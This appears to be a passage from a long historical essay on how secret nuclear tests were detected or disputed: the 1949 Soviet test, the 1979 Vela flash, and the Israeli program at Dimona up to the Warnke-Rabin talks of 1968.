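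Hillenkoetter told Truman on 9 September in a cautious memorandum. Hillenkoetter (1949), *Report of Surveillance*, lists four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State, and waste or an explosion at a Soviet atomic plant. A volcano north of Japan had erupted on 2 September, the day before the first filter came in.

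The contaminated air crossed North America and headed for Britain. With Truman's permission, American officials warned the British, who sent up special flights and collected their own traces. The next routine British sampling flight was not due until 14 September, and Burr thinks the British might have missed important evidence without the warning.

The Navy's results suggest that by September 1949 detection was mostly not a matter of luck. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three of the Navy scientists, report in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* that their detector at Kodiak gave a strong signal in the rain of 6 to 12 September, and that an air monitor in Washington registered a signal on the 10th. The Kodiak rainwater yielded tens of thousands of counts a minute. If the Air Force had missed the cloud, the Navy would probably have found it about a week later. The Navy team had also run some 75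 instruments around the continent in 1948, then took most of them out of service. The three scientists believe most of the American stations would have picked up the Soviet test if they had still been running.

An explosion of this size in the open air, with the wind blowing toward Alaska, was hard to miss for anyone who was looking, but in early 1947 nobody was. The Soviets also made detection easier, because they didn't know the Americans had such a system and so had no reason to hide the test from it. Even so, only the debris revealed the test. The acoustic and seismic records showed nothing at the time, though a second, very careful search of the acoustic records found weak signals at two stations.

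### How chemists dated the explosion

Because radioactivity alone was weak evidence of a test, the scientists had to show that all of it came from a single explosion and when that explosion happened. At Tracerlab's laboratory in Berkeley, they dissolved the filters, separated the fission products and measured each one.

Fission produces these isotopes in known proportions, and each decays at its own rate. Barium-140, for example, has a half-life of about 12.8 days, and zirconium-95 has a half-life of about 64 days. After ten days, 58% of the barium and 90% of the zirconium are left. The ratio of barium to zirconium has therefore dropped to 0.58/0.90, or about 65%, of what it was at the moment of the explosion.

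The ratio has a half-life of its own. Since 1/12.8 − 1/64 = 1/16, it halves every 16 days, so the age of a sample in days is

t = 16 × log₂(R₀/R)

where R₀ is the ratio at the start and R is the ratio now. Suppose that on 12 September a chemist found the ratio at 54.5% of its starting value. The formula gives 14 days, and so an explosion on 29 August.

The amount of debris the filter caught doesn't affect the calculated date, provided that it caught both elements in the proportions in which the bomb made them. The chemists did need to know R₀, for which they relied on their experience of the American tests and on samples that Los Alamos irradiated for them as a standard. They also had to measure the ratio accurately, because an error of 5% moves the date by more than a day.

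They repeated this with several isotopes. If all the material came from one explosion, every pair should give the same date of formation. A reactor makes fission products for months, so material leaking from one would give a range of dates. This was the main argument against the source being Hanford or an ordinary leak from a Soviet plant.

According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, an hour off the actual time. Some of that accuracy must have been luck, given how much a small error matters. The Air Force's official report gave a range of 27 to 30 August, and the Navy's chemists said only that the fission had probably occurred no earlier than 24 August.

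The debris also showed what sort of bomb it was. It contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, so the scientists inferred that a shell of natural uranium surrounded the core. They judged the core to be plutonium, which made the bomb a near copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Navy chemists later separated plutonium from the Kodiak rainwater, and its mix of isotopes indicated an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

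### The doubters, and the word "explosion"

A senior AEC scientist, John Manley, estimated that by 14 September, 95 percent of the experts studying the data were convinced. The Air Force still wanted outside judges, so it asked Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during the war, to chair a panel that included Oppenheimer. The panel heard from Tracerlab, Los Alamos, the Navy and the British, and reported on 20 September that it believed the Soviets had set off an atomic bomb. Truman got the news that day according to *Invention & Technology*, or the next day according to Lynch's *How the U.S. Found Out About Russia's First Nuclear Test* (2019).

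Some senior officials, including Truman, were slow to accept the finding, as the Modern War Institute article noted. In January 1953, a few days after leaving office, Truman told reporters that he was still not convinced the Russians had a bomb, because he doubted they had the know-how to put such a complicated mechanism together. He said this even though the Soviets had tested twice more in the autumn of 1951 and American laboratories had analyzed the debris.

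His doubts probably explain why the *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) reports "an atomic explosion", although the Bush panel had been willing to say "bomb". Truman gave no reason in the statement, so this is an inference, but "explosion" would still have been correct if the cause had turned out to be some violent accident.

The timing of the announcement was partly forced. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, says the White House wanted to announce the test before the Kremlin could boast about it. In Northrup and Rock's account, officials were meeting on 23 September to settle the text, and someone had proposed waiting a few days for fuller analysis. During the meeting, the president's secretary learned by telephone that a rumor of the test was about to become public, and the statement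 went out at once.

Moscow did not admit to a test even then. It tried instead to give the impression that it had had the bomb since 1947.

### What the debris could not show

Forecasters had to go back to guessing about the size of the Soviet arsenal, how fast it was growing and whether aircraft could deliver it, and now they tended to guess high. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence judged that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States and fly home. By Burr's account, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. The CIA's 1948 forecast had allowed for at most 50 Soviet bombs in 1955. In April 1950 the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* tentatively expected 100 during 1953 and 200 between mid-1954 and the end of 1955. The estimate acknowledged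 that nobody had yet made a realistic assessment of the Soviet ability to deliver bombs to American targets. The CIA had spent months trying to agree with the other agencies on what the bomb meant for the risk of war, then gave up and published the estimate with dissents from the State Department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force.

That paper also contains a second threshold, which mattered more to American planners than the first. The military services thought that about 200 bombs, delivered on the right targets, might knock the United States out of a war. By the CIA's figures, the Soviets might be able to do this some time after mid-1954. No event like a test would show that they had reached this threshold, so American officials could only project the date from estimates of uranium and reactors. They had used the same method to estimate 1953 for the first Soviet bomb.

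### The hydrogen bomb and the argument over preventive war

Truman's first large response was to direct the Atomic Energy Commission, in January 1950, to continue work on a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. The physicist Edward Teller had wanted one for years, but others strongly opposed it because they feared what it could do or doubted that anyone could make it. The Soviets had kept their test quiet partly to avoid provoking the United States to speed up its weapons work like this.

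The test also revived talk of attacking the Soviet Union, although it was too late to save the American monopoly. The Soviet arsenal was still tiny, so those who favored war could argue for attacking before it grew. Their new deadline was the date when the Soviets would have enough bombs to cripple the United States.

NSC-68, a secret policy review that State and Defense Department officials finished in April 1950, considered preventive war. It acknowledged that some Americans wanted to go to war deliberately and soon, and it treated mid-1954, when the Soviet Union was projected to have 200 bombs, as the date of greatest danger. It still rejected a preventive attack, partly because the attack would probably fail militarily. The United States could deliver a powerful atomic blow, but NSC-68 did not expect the Kremlin to surrender, and the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and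 Asia. It also argued that many Americans would find such a war repugnant and that winning it would bring a stable peace no closer. It left pre-emption open, but its main recommendation was a very large military buildup.

The loudest public calls for preventive war came in the summer of 1950, after North Korea had invaded the South, so the Soviet bomb was not their only cause. In August Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic sites within a week if ordered to. Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, who had certified the Soviet test to the Secretary of Defense a year earlier, suspended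 him. Truman said in a broadcast on 1 September that the United States did not believe in preventive war.

Uncertainty about whether the Soviets had crossed the threshold played little part in this decision. NSC-68 treated the Soviet bomb as a fact and included a forecast, though a shaky one, of the future Soviet arsenal. It rejected war as unlikely to bring a quick American victory and as morally wrong.

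## Can a signal prove a test? The Vela flash of 1979

Just before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, an aging American satellite called Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light somewhere over the far southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. It looked like the flash of a small nuclear explosion. Air Force planes found none of the kind of radioactive debris that had proved the Soviet test in 1949, and American scientists and officials have disagreed ever since about whether there was a test. The published evidence now favors a test, but some of the most important evidence is still secret.

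### Why a nuclear explosion flashes twice

Within a microsecond, a nuclear explosion turns the bomb's materials into plasma at about ten million degrees. X-rays from the plasma heat the surrounding air, and the resulting fireball expands behind a shock front. The fireball brightens as its surface grows, then dims as the shock front cools, because the front is opaque and hides the hotter gas inside. As the front cools further, it becomes transparent, and light from the interior raises the brightness to a second peak. This peak lasts about a hundred times as long as the first and carries 99 percent of the energy. *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, a 2017 reanalysis by Wright and De Geer, says that natural processes might match either the brightness of such a flash or its timing, but not both.

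The timing also gives the yield, because a bigger explosion takes longer to reach each stage. In the Vela flash, the dip came after 5 milliseconds and the second peak after 53. According to computer models of the fireball, these times fit a yield of one to two kilotons.

Vela 6911 carried two bhangmeters, sensors that measure brightness with a silicon photodiode. A bhangmeter starts recording when the light is bright enough and rising fast enough. The two sat about 30 centimeters apart, one more sensitive than the other, and covered the whole visible face of the Earth from 110,000 kilometers up. They couldn't locate a flash within that view, and a third instrument meant to do so did not trigger because the light was too faint. Analysts used what other satellites could and couldn't see to narrow the source to a region that the National Security Archive (2006) describes as 3,000 miles across.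 The region included parts of two oceans, the tip of Africa and some of Antarctica.

The readings of Vela 6911's two sensors closely followed their usual relation during the first peak of the flash but not during the second. If the sensors read 20 and 10 at one moment, the second sensor should read 10 whenever the first reads 20. This had held for 12 earlier nuclear explosions. Something close to the satellite could have changed the relation, because two sensors 30 centimeters apart see a nearby object differently.

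Most officials at first took the signal for a test. The CIA called in three scientists within days, among them the physicist and bomb designer Richard Garwin. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (2019), Garwin recalls saying that it was too soon to tell but that he would bet two to one on an explosion. By January 1980 the CIA's own estimate was "90% plus", according to a White House memo quoted in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery*, Cohen and Burr's report on a 2019 conference of people who had worked on the case.

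### The Ruina panel

In October 1979 Frank Press, President Carter's science adviser, appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT. One of them, Richard Muller, recalled at the conference that after the first briefings they all thought the flash had been a nuclear test. The panel eventually concluded that it was "probably not". *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press 1980), a memo to the director of the CIA, gives their reasons: nobody had found persuasive supporting evidence, the two sensors disagreed in a way not seen in earlier explosions, and the Vela satellites had previously recorded odd signals that somewhat resembled nuclear ones.

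Analysts called these odd signals the "zoo". There were about a hundred of them, though the count depends on the definition. Lightning and cosmic rays easily explained hundreds of thousands of other triggers. The panel thought the September flash was probably another zoo signal. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris, which reflected sunlight into the sensors. The first few fast particles would have caused the short first peak, and the slower mass of debris behind them would have caused the long second one. The panel did not insist on this explanation, and nobody built a model to test it.

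The lack of bomb debris was a serious problem for the case for a test. Air Force planes flew 25 sampling sorties by the end of October and found none. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the first planes didn't fly until several days after the flash, whereas in 1949 patrols were already flying when the wind carried the Soviet cloud toward them. John Deutch, then Undersecretary of Energy, called the delay "chillingly bad", although he still thinks there was no test. No other satellite saw the flash either, including two early-warning satellites whose coverage partly overlapped with Vela 6911's. Thick cloud or a source outside their view could explain that.

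Panel members have expressed different degrees of confidence that the flash was not a test. One told a journalist in 1980 that the panel's odds had moved from four to one for a test to four to one against. Muller said in 2019 that the panel really thought the chance was zero but had put it more gently out of "scientific politeness". Garwin said the same year that he no longer favored a test as the explanation, but that new evidence could change his mind.

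### Was the satellite at fault?

Christopher Wright, a physicist in Canberra, and Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish specialist in detecting nuclear tests, argue that the mismatch came from the satellite. The bhangmeters also received sunlight reflected from the Earth and perhaps from the satellite's structure. Their electronics normally cancelled this background, but stopped doing so once a flash triggered them. The satellite turned once every 64 seconds, so the background could then rise or fall while the sensors were recording.

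In recordings of earlier explosions, the drift usually appeared after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel had cut off its 12 comparison recordings where the drift began. But when engineers tested Vela 6911 after the flash, the drift sometimes began after 10 to 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. A drift that early could have distorted a peak at 53 milliseconds. The drift also tended to be larger on the more sensitive sensor, which several teams had judged the less reliable of the two. In May 1980, a report from Sandia, one of the weapons laboratories, proposed that the drift explained the mismatch. The next month, Press told the CIA that the laboratories had found no physical explanation for it.

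Wright and De Geer also found that the satellite had a faulty memory from July 1972 to March 1978. The fault wiped out everything after about the first 30 milliseconds of each recording, including most of the second peak for all but the smallest explosions. Between the end of the fault and the September flash, Vela 6911 detected one confirmed explosion, a Chinese test too weak to trigger the less sensitive sensor. So the panel was comparing the flash with recordings at least seven years old, and it didn't mention the fault in its report. Laser calibrations had shown both sensors working normally, but the laser pulses lasted only a millisecond, so they were a poor test of how the sensors would record a flash hundreds of times longer.

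The meteoroid explanation is hard to reconcile with the satellite's shape. Of its 26 faces, 24 held solar panels, and only the six panels next to the sensors' face could have thrown debris promptly into the sensors' view. When something hits a brittle panel at several kilometers a second, most of the ejected mass flies straight out from the surface, in this case away from the sensors. A finer spray could have crossed their view, but it would have contained hundreds or thousands of particles, and there is no obvious way these would have produced two separate pulses. A 1980 contractor's study had already considered a single piece of debris as the cause and called that explanation "so improbable as to stress reason".

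This is a strong case against the panel's preferred explanation. It is less conclusive against the idea that the flash was some kind of zoo signal, because nobody fully understands those signals. Laboratory experiments suggest that many of them came from meteoroids striking the inside of a sensor's sunshade, but Wright and De Geer say they can't explain why such a hit would trigger both sensors.

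Leonard Weiss, then a Senate staff director, saw the zoo recordings in early 1981 and says that none came close to the classic nuclear shape. He has argued for years that Israel tested a bomb and that Washington covered it up. Muller disagreed sharply at the conference, saying the panel had learned that double-humped pulses were common and accusing those who believed in a test of confirmation bias. De Geer replied that there were at most about a hundred unexplained signals, none with a good double pulse. The panel's report is closer to De Geer's account, since it counts only "a few" signals with two separate pulses among several hundred.

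### Sound, sheep and the upper atmosphere

The Naval Research Laboratory assigned about 30 scientists to the problem. Low-frequency sound can travel across an ocean in a deep layer of water that traps it, and the United States had hydrophones there to track submarines and missile splashdowns. Analysts can locate a sound's source by comparing when it reached several hydrophones. The laboratory traced a large signal to the shallow water around Marion and Prince Edward Islands, which belong to South Africa and lie about 2,200 kilometers southeast of Cape Town.

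The signal reached hydrophones at Ascension Island, in the mid-Atlantic, about 110 minutes after the flash. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1.5 kilometers a second, so the signal would have covered some 10,000 kilometers, well over the direct distance from the islands. Alan Berman, the laboratory's research director, believed the sound had bounced off the Antarctic continental shelf. In *The VELA Incident*, Berman (2019) says Ruina found this preposterous. Garwin, who had worked on underwater sound for decades, rejected Berman's charge that the panel didn't understand the subject, and noted that a reflected signal can be stronger than a direct one.

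Berman claimed only a preponderance of evidence for a test. His team also knew of a CIA sensor system that should have detected an explosion and hadn't, which the panel counted as evidence against the finding. His memory is unreliable on at least one point. He recalls learning that sunrise on the islands' highest peak came ten minutes after the explosion, to within a second. That timing matched American and Soviet testing practice and made him think he had his "smoking gun". But De Geer and Wright calculated that sunrise at the islands came 2 hours and 24 minutes after the flash, a figure Garwin copied into his notes. The discrepancy doesn't affect the acoustic analysis, but it is a good reason to want the original report rather than a recollection of it.

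The panel reached its conclusion without that 300-page report, which the laboratory sent to the White House on 30 June 1980, more than a month after the panel had finished. The panel did have some early data from Berman's team, and it heard a fuller briefing that December.

As part of a long-running study, a doctor in Melbourne regularly sent thyroid glands from slaughtered sheep to Lester Van Middlesworth, a professor in Tennessee, who checked them for iodine-131. Nuclear explosions produce this isotope, and grazing animals concentrate it in the thyroid. Glands from sheep slaughtered on 22 October 1979 showed a faint signal, and two November batches showed fainter ones. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), the second of their two papers, De Geer and Wright argue that these sheep could have grazed under the fallout from a small test in the southern Indian Ocean.

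The signal was bound to be faint. Iodine-131 has a half-life of 8 days, so only about 1 percent of the original iodine would have been left when Van Middlesworth measured the October glands on 12 November, 51 days after the flash. De Geer and Wright put the main peak at 3.2 standard deviations above the background. When Van Middlesworth measured the same glands again nine months later, the signal had gone, as it should if it came from iodine-131 rather than a long-lived natural isotope. One panel member had dismissed the work after seeing an unshielded detector in the laboratory, but according to De Geer and Wright, the thyroids were measured with a different detector, shielded by four inches of lead. The glands therefore probably did contain iodine-131. Its source is less certain, since hospitals and reactors also release it, and New Zealand's radiation laboratory found no fallout.

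The last piece of evidence is much weaker. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a ripple in the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, moving at about the right speed and from the right direction. There was a 1-in-50 chance of this happening by accident, but people were searching many kinds of data, which made a false match somewhere more likely. Anyone who checks 50 unrelated records, each with a 1-in-50 chance of a false match, has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. The scientists at Arecibo never claimed a definite link, and the Naval Research Laboratory dismissed it.

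### Putting numbers on it

By Bayes's rule, the odds that the Vela flash was a test equal the rate at which secret tests would produce such a recording divided by the rate at which spurious signals would.

Start with the spurious signals. One study counted 83 zoo events in 22.8 sensor-years (a sensor-year is one sensor working for one year), or about 3.6 a year. Wright and De Geer took two features of the September flash, its dimness and its length. Of the 83 events, 39 were dim enough and 3 lasted more than 100 milliseconds. If the two features are independent, the share of zoo events with both is

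39/83 × 3/83 ≈ 0.017

or about 1 in 59. Wright and De Geer get 0.017 too, but then say that such an event should turn up once in 5,000 zoo events, or almost 1,400 sensor-years. This is a slip, apparently from dividing by 83 once too often. The correct figure is one in 59 events, or one every 16 sensor-years.

Real look-alikes must be rarer than that, because the September flash also had a nuclear-looking first peak and consistent timing. How much rarer is the difficult question, so the example tries several values. The other assumptions are only for illustration:

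- Each year there is a 1-in-20 chance of a secret atmospheric test in the satellite's view.
- If there is one, there is a 1-in-5 chance that the aging sensors disagree as they did.

Together these give 0.01 such recordings a year from tests. If 1 in 59 zoo events looks like the flash, spurious signals give 3.6/59, or about 0.06, recordings a year. The odds of a test are then 0.01 to 0.06, so its probability is about 14 percent.

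Suppose the underwater sound and the iodine are each five times as likely if there was a test as if there wasn't, and the failure to find debris is half as likely. If the three findings are independent, they multiply the odds of a test by 5 × 5 × ½ = 12.5. But the sound and the iodine were both found in a search that began after the flash, by people who knew what they hoped to match, so these two findings may not be independent. If the second adds nothing to the first, the multiplier is only 5 × ½ = 2.5.

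| Share of zoo events that look like the flash | Flash alone | With other evidence, findings overlapping | With other evidence, findings independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 59 | 14% | 29% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 93% | 97% | 99% |

The slip from 59 to 5,000 would by itself change the answer from 14 to 93 percent. Counting zoo events can't settle which row is right either, because even if none of 83 events looked like a nuclear flash, the true share could still easily be as high as 3 percent. Any argument for a much smaller share has to come from physics, which is why it matters so much where debris from a solar panel would go.

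The probability of a test also depends on how likely a secret test seemed beforehand. If the chance was 1 in 200 a year, the middle row's probability based on the flash alone falls from 73 percent to 22 percent. A scientist who thought no government would take the risk and an intelligence analyst who had been watching two nuclear programs in the region could reasonably disagree about the same recording. But on the physics, the middle and bottom rows look more realistic than the top one, and a test is the more likely explanation.

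### If it was a test, whose was it?

None of the sensor data identifies a country. South Africa was the first suspect because the islands belong to it, and the Soviets had found a South African test site in the Kalahari desert two years earlier. But John Despres, the CIA's senior officer for proliferation at the time, doubts that South Africa had enough enriched uranium for the only device it had designed. The historian Anna-Mart van Wyk thinks it had enough for a test but had no complete bomb, so it would have needed a partner. Nobody at the 2019 conference doubted that Israel had the material. Despres's best guess in 1979 was an Israeli test with South African logistical support, and most people who believe there was a test now think Israel was responsible.

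The direct evidence for an Israeli test is hearsay. Dan Raviv, a CBS reporter, reported the test in 1980 on the word of an unnamed Israeli politician and lost his press credentials. An Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT hinted at a test, and officials in Washington decided not to follow up. The National Security Agency was long rumored to have intercepted proof, but its director at the time, Bobby Inman, firmly denied it.

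In his diary for 22 September 1979, Carter listed the possibilities as South Africa, "Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". On 27 February 1980 he wrote of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test near the southern end of Africa. This later entry shows what Carter had come to believe, though people often quote it as if it settled the matter. Berman thinks "our scientists" meant his own laboratory. If he is right, the entry isn't separate evidence from the acoustic study.

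The Carter administration had good reasons to prefer doubt about what caused the flash. Confirming an Israeli test would have meant accusing a friendly government of breaking the 1963 treaty against atmospheric tests, and could have forced Carter to cut off aid under American sanctions laws. Israel had signed its peace treaty with Egypt only six months before. Carter had also just signed an arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Senate was unlikely to welcome news that a small test could go unconfirmed. In January 1980 a National Security Council paper set out options for what to say in public, including stressing that nobody could tell whether the event was nuclear.

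According to a State Department memo, *Naval Research Laboratory NRL Analysis of Data Relevant to 22 September 1979* (Martin, 1980), Jack Varona, a senior official of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a whitewash. Garwin and Muller deny that anyone put pressure on them, and Garwin says that he and the members he knew well would have resigned first. Both sides could be right, because the panel was instructed to look for a natural explanation, and scientists can do that honestly and still give a government the doubt it wants. Alden Mullins, a weapons laboratory analyst, remembers Ruina saying in 1985 that finding a natural explanation had been his job, but Muller says that Ruina did not speak for the rest of the panel. Despres thought pressure was unnecessary, because any action would have required stronger proof than the intelligence could supply.

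Press wrote that if the satellite had failed, it had "failed safe", giving a false alarm rather than missing an explosion. He advised the agencies to keep their detection thresholds low enough that they would still get occasional false alarms. That is sensible for a monitoring system, but it means that a single alarm can't be treated as proof of a test.

### The accusation against China

In February 2026 the American government accused China of secretly testing a nuclear device in June 2020. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network couldn't settle the dispute, because the two seismic events it recorded were far below the level at which it can identify an explosion.

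The Vela flash, at one to two kilotons, would be above that level. It would also have been in the open air, where today's network could monitor for the pressure wave, the debris and the sound in the sea. Garwin's notes cite a calculation that an explosion at the surface of the water drives about 1.5 percent of its energy downward. For the Vela flash that would be 15 to 30 tons, and the network's hydrophones can detect an underwater explosion of one ton. The comparison is rough, but a repeat of 1979 would probably not stay a mystery for long, though a very small underground explosion still could.

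Washington also treated the two cases differently. In 1979 it had a satellite recording that most of its analysts read as a nuclear explosion, and it chose not to accuse anyone. In 2026 it openly accused China, although the public seismic evidence was much weaker. Officials may have had secret intelligence about the Chinese event. But the suspects in 1979 included a friendly country, while the suspect in 2026 was a rival, and that probably affected the decisions.

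### What could still settle the Vela case

The Naval Research Laboratory's report comes first, preferably with the original hydrophone recordings. Garwin says he "might well recognize" the flash as a nuclear explosion if he could read the report. He wants the data because he has seen acoustic evidence fail before. He served on the committee that examined a police recording said to contain the shots that killed President Kennedy and showed that it did not. By 2020 the Navy seemed to have found the report and had begun reviewing it for release. The Ruina panel also wrote a supplementary report in early 1981 on the later acoustic work and the sheep, but historians had not been able to find a copy.

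If Vela 6911 saw the world's last atmospheric nuclear test, which China carried out on 16 October 1980, its recording could test the explanation for the mismatch. The US government has never said whether it did. The panel's main objection would be much weaker if the satellite's two sensors disagreed about the second peak of that undisputed explosion, and stronger if they agreed, though the background drift varied from one recording to the next. A complete set of the zoo recordings would also help, since outsiders have seen only a handful.

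Even all of this might not show who was responsible. Historians would need Israeli or South African records, such as ship logs, to establish that, and neither government has acknowledged a test.

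## Does a state need a test to become nuclear-armed? Israel, South Africa and Pakistan

Israel probably had nuclear weapons by about 1967, twelve years before the 1979 flash, whether or not it caused the flash. South Africa built six bombs without a confirmed test and later dismantled them. Pakistan could have assembled a bomb about ten years before it tested one in 1998. Outsiders had to judge all three programs from evidence other than a confirmed test, and American officials often had reasons not to want a firm answer.

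An untested bomb can still be reliable. South Africa built gun-type bombs, and the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima was also a gun-type design that had never been tested. Implosion bombs are harder to get right, but engineers can check much of a design with a "cold test", in which they fire the explosives around a core of ordinary uranium that can't sustain a chain reaction. Pakistani scientists say they did this in 1983. A state can also use a design that another country has tested, and Pakistan is widely believed to have used one from China.

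### The late discovery of Dimona

In 1958 Israel secretly began building a reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help. According to the National Security Archive (2015), the US government first learned of the project in the summer of 1960, when an American businessman mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv. When the American ambassador later asked an Israeli official about the site, the official said it was a textile plant. The official wrote in 2015 that he had made this up on the spot.

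American analysts understood Dimona better in their first weeks of studying it than for most of the following decade. On 2 December 1960 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, which brought together the agencies' nuclear specialists, reported that the complex would include a plant for separating plutonium. This was crucial because a reactor alone can't supply a bomb. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, say that every later American report they know of treated the question as unsettled until the late 1960s. The committee did not explain how it knew, as Al Majalla's *How Israel deceived the US and built the bomb* points out, which may be why later analysts didn't rely on its report.

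The two-year delay may have decided the outcome. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* argues that the late 1950s were perhaps the only time Washington could have stopped the project, by pressing France and Israel and offering Israel a security guarantee. France was building its own bomb and might have refused. But by the time the Americans knew what to object to, much of the reactor complex had already been built.

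Presidents Kennedy and Johnson instead got Israel to accept roughly yearly visits by American scientists. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* reports that the visitors found no evidence of weapons work in 1964 or 1965 but thought further regular visits essential. The separation plant was underground, and the staff had reportedly walled off the elevators that led down to it. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol tried to put off the January 1965 visit until after that November's elections. American officials refused because Dimona would then have gone almost two years without a visit, long enough for Israel to make plutonium for weapons. Robert Webber, the science attaché in Tel Aviv, may have been the only American official who understood the site at the time, according to a commentary reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library.

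The scientists knew that these weren't proper inspections. After the last visit, in July 1969, they reported that they hadn't been able to make a "full examination". The National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006) records that some of them blamed Washington, which they said was "not prepared to support a real 'inspection' effort". The visits still did harm, because officials treated the failure to find anything as evidence that Israel had no weapons program. A State Department paper for Johnson's meeting with Eshkol in January 1968, when Israel probably already had a bomb, said the visits had made the department "reasonably, though not entirely, confident" of this.

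### Two devices in June 1967

*Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr 2006) reports that Israel reached the nuclear threshold by late 1966 and decided not to test. The National Security Archive's *About 'Israel and the Bomb'* summarizes a 1998 book by the Israeli scholar Avner Cohen. According to that summary, Israel had two deliverable nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war and had placed this small capability on "operational alert" during the crisis in late May.

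Israel has never confirmed this, and Cohen had to rely heavily on interviews. Yitzhak Yaakov, an army officer who had worked on weapons development, told him about a plan to set off a device on a mountain in Sinai as a warning if the war went badly. Memories recorded thirty years later are weaker evidence than documents, but these came from people who had taken part and had little to gain by talking. In 2001, Israel arrested Yaakov over his disclosures, and he received a two-year suspended sentence.

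In 1960 and again in 1966, President Nasser of Egypt threatened a preventive war if Israel got close to a bomb. He doesn't seem to have thought in 1967 that the time for one had come. In November 1966 the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban, told the American embassy that Egypt was "fairly relaxed" about Israel's nuclear intentions, according to a telegram in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* (1966). Eban was not a neutral witness, since he was also arguing that it was best to keep Egypt uncertain.

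Nasser's actions the following May fit Eban's description fairly well. He sent his army into Sinai after a false Soviet warning that Israel was massing troops against Syria, then expelled the UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. None of these moves was aimed at Dimona, but Egyptian aircraft flew over the reactor twice that month, and it was among the targets of an air strike that Nasser called off. A few writers think that destroying Dimona was the real purpose of the crisis, but most historians disagree. Egypt's military archives are closed, but suspicion of Dimona probably affected Egypt's choice of targets more than its decision to risk war. The overflights had a greater effect in Israel, where leaders feared for the reactor and so had another reason to strike first.

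Nasser didn't know that Israel had two devices, so he had no occasion to carry out his threat. But for the same reason, the devices couldn't deter him from sending his army into Sinai.

Johnson had wanted to reassure Nasser further. His officials asked Eshkol to let them tell Nasser that the visits had shown Dimona to be peaceful, but Eshkol strongly objected because he wanted to keep Nasser guessing. The reassurance would have been false, though the officials didn't know that.

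### Warnke, Rabin and the word "introduce"

In 1968 Israel was trying to buy 50 American F-4 Phantom fighter-bombers. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, wanted to use the sale to halt Israel's nuclear program. He proposed that Israel sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspections of specified sites twice a year, and not make or acquire nuclear weapons without American knowledge or consent. On 8 November the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, called such conditions "completely unacceptable". The next day President Johnson decided to sell the planes without those conditions, according to the State Department's *Volume Summary*, a guide to its published records.

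Since 1965 Israel had pledged not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. On 12 November Warnke and Rabin spent a session discussing what that meant, and the American Center for Democracy reprints parts of the record. Rabin, who said he was giving his personal view as a former military man, did not count an untested weapon as a weapon. He also said that a weapon had to be publicly acknowledged, because "the fact that you have got it must be known." Warnke asked whether an "unadvertised, untested nuclear device" was therefore not a nuclear weapon, and Rabin agreed that it was not. Warnke pointed out that the Hiroshima bomb had never been tested before the Americans used it.

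In their 2006 article, Cohen and Burr wrote that Rabin required both a test and a public declaration. In *DOD's Paul Warnke Warned in Early 1969* (2014), they wrote that he required a test or some other official acknowledgement. The record supports the later version, because when Warnke asked about a device that was advertised but untested, Rabin said that this would count as introduction. His answer seems to conflict with his remark that an untested weapon isn't a weapon, but the two are consistent if he cared about publicity and a test mattered mainly because everyone would hear about it.

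Warnke counted possession as introduction. In a February 1969 memo to the new secretary of defense, he wrote that having all the physical components of a weapon amounted to introducing it. At the end of the talks, he had sent Rabin a letter saying that "physical possession and control of nuclear arms" would be introduction, which appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Rabin telephoned, worried that the letter might suggest Israel agreed, and Warnke changed its last sentence. The National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT* concludes that Israel won.

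Rabin's definition was convenient for Israel, but it was not absurd. The treaty that Warnke wanted him to sign defines a nuclear-weapon state in a way that requires an explosion, which is close to Rabin's view, although its ban on manufacturing a device is close to Warnke's.

Warnke told Cohen years later that when he heard Rabin's interpretation, he realized that Israel already had the bomb. Warnke already had other reasons for suspicion. A week earlier, he had told Rabin that the United States had learned facts about the program that came as a "surprise and shock to us". The US government still has not declassified what he said next.

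### The Nixon-Meir understanding

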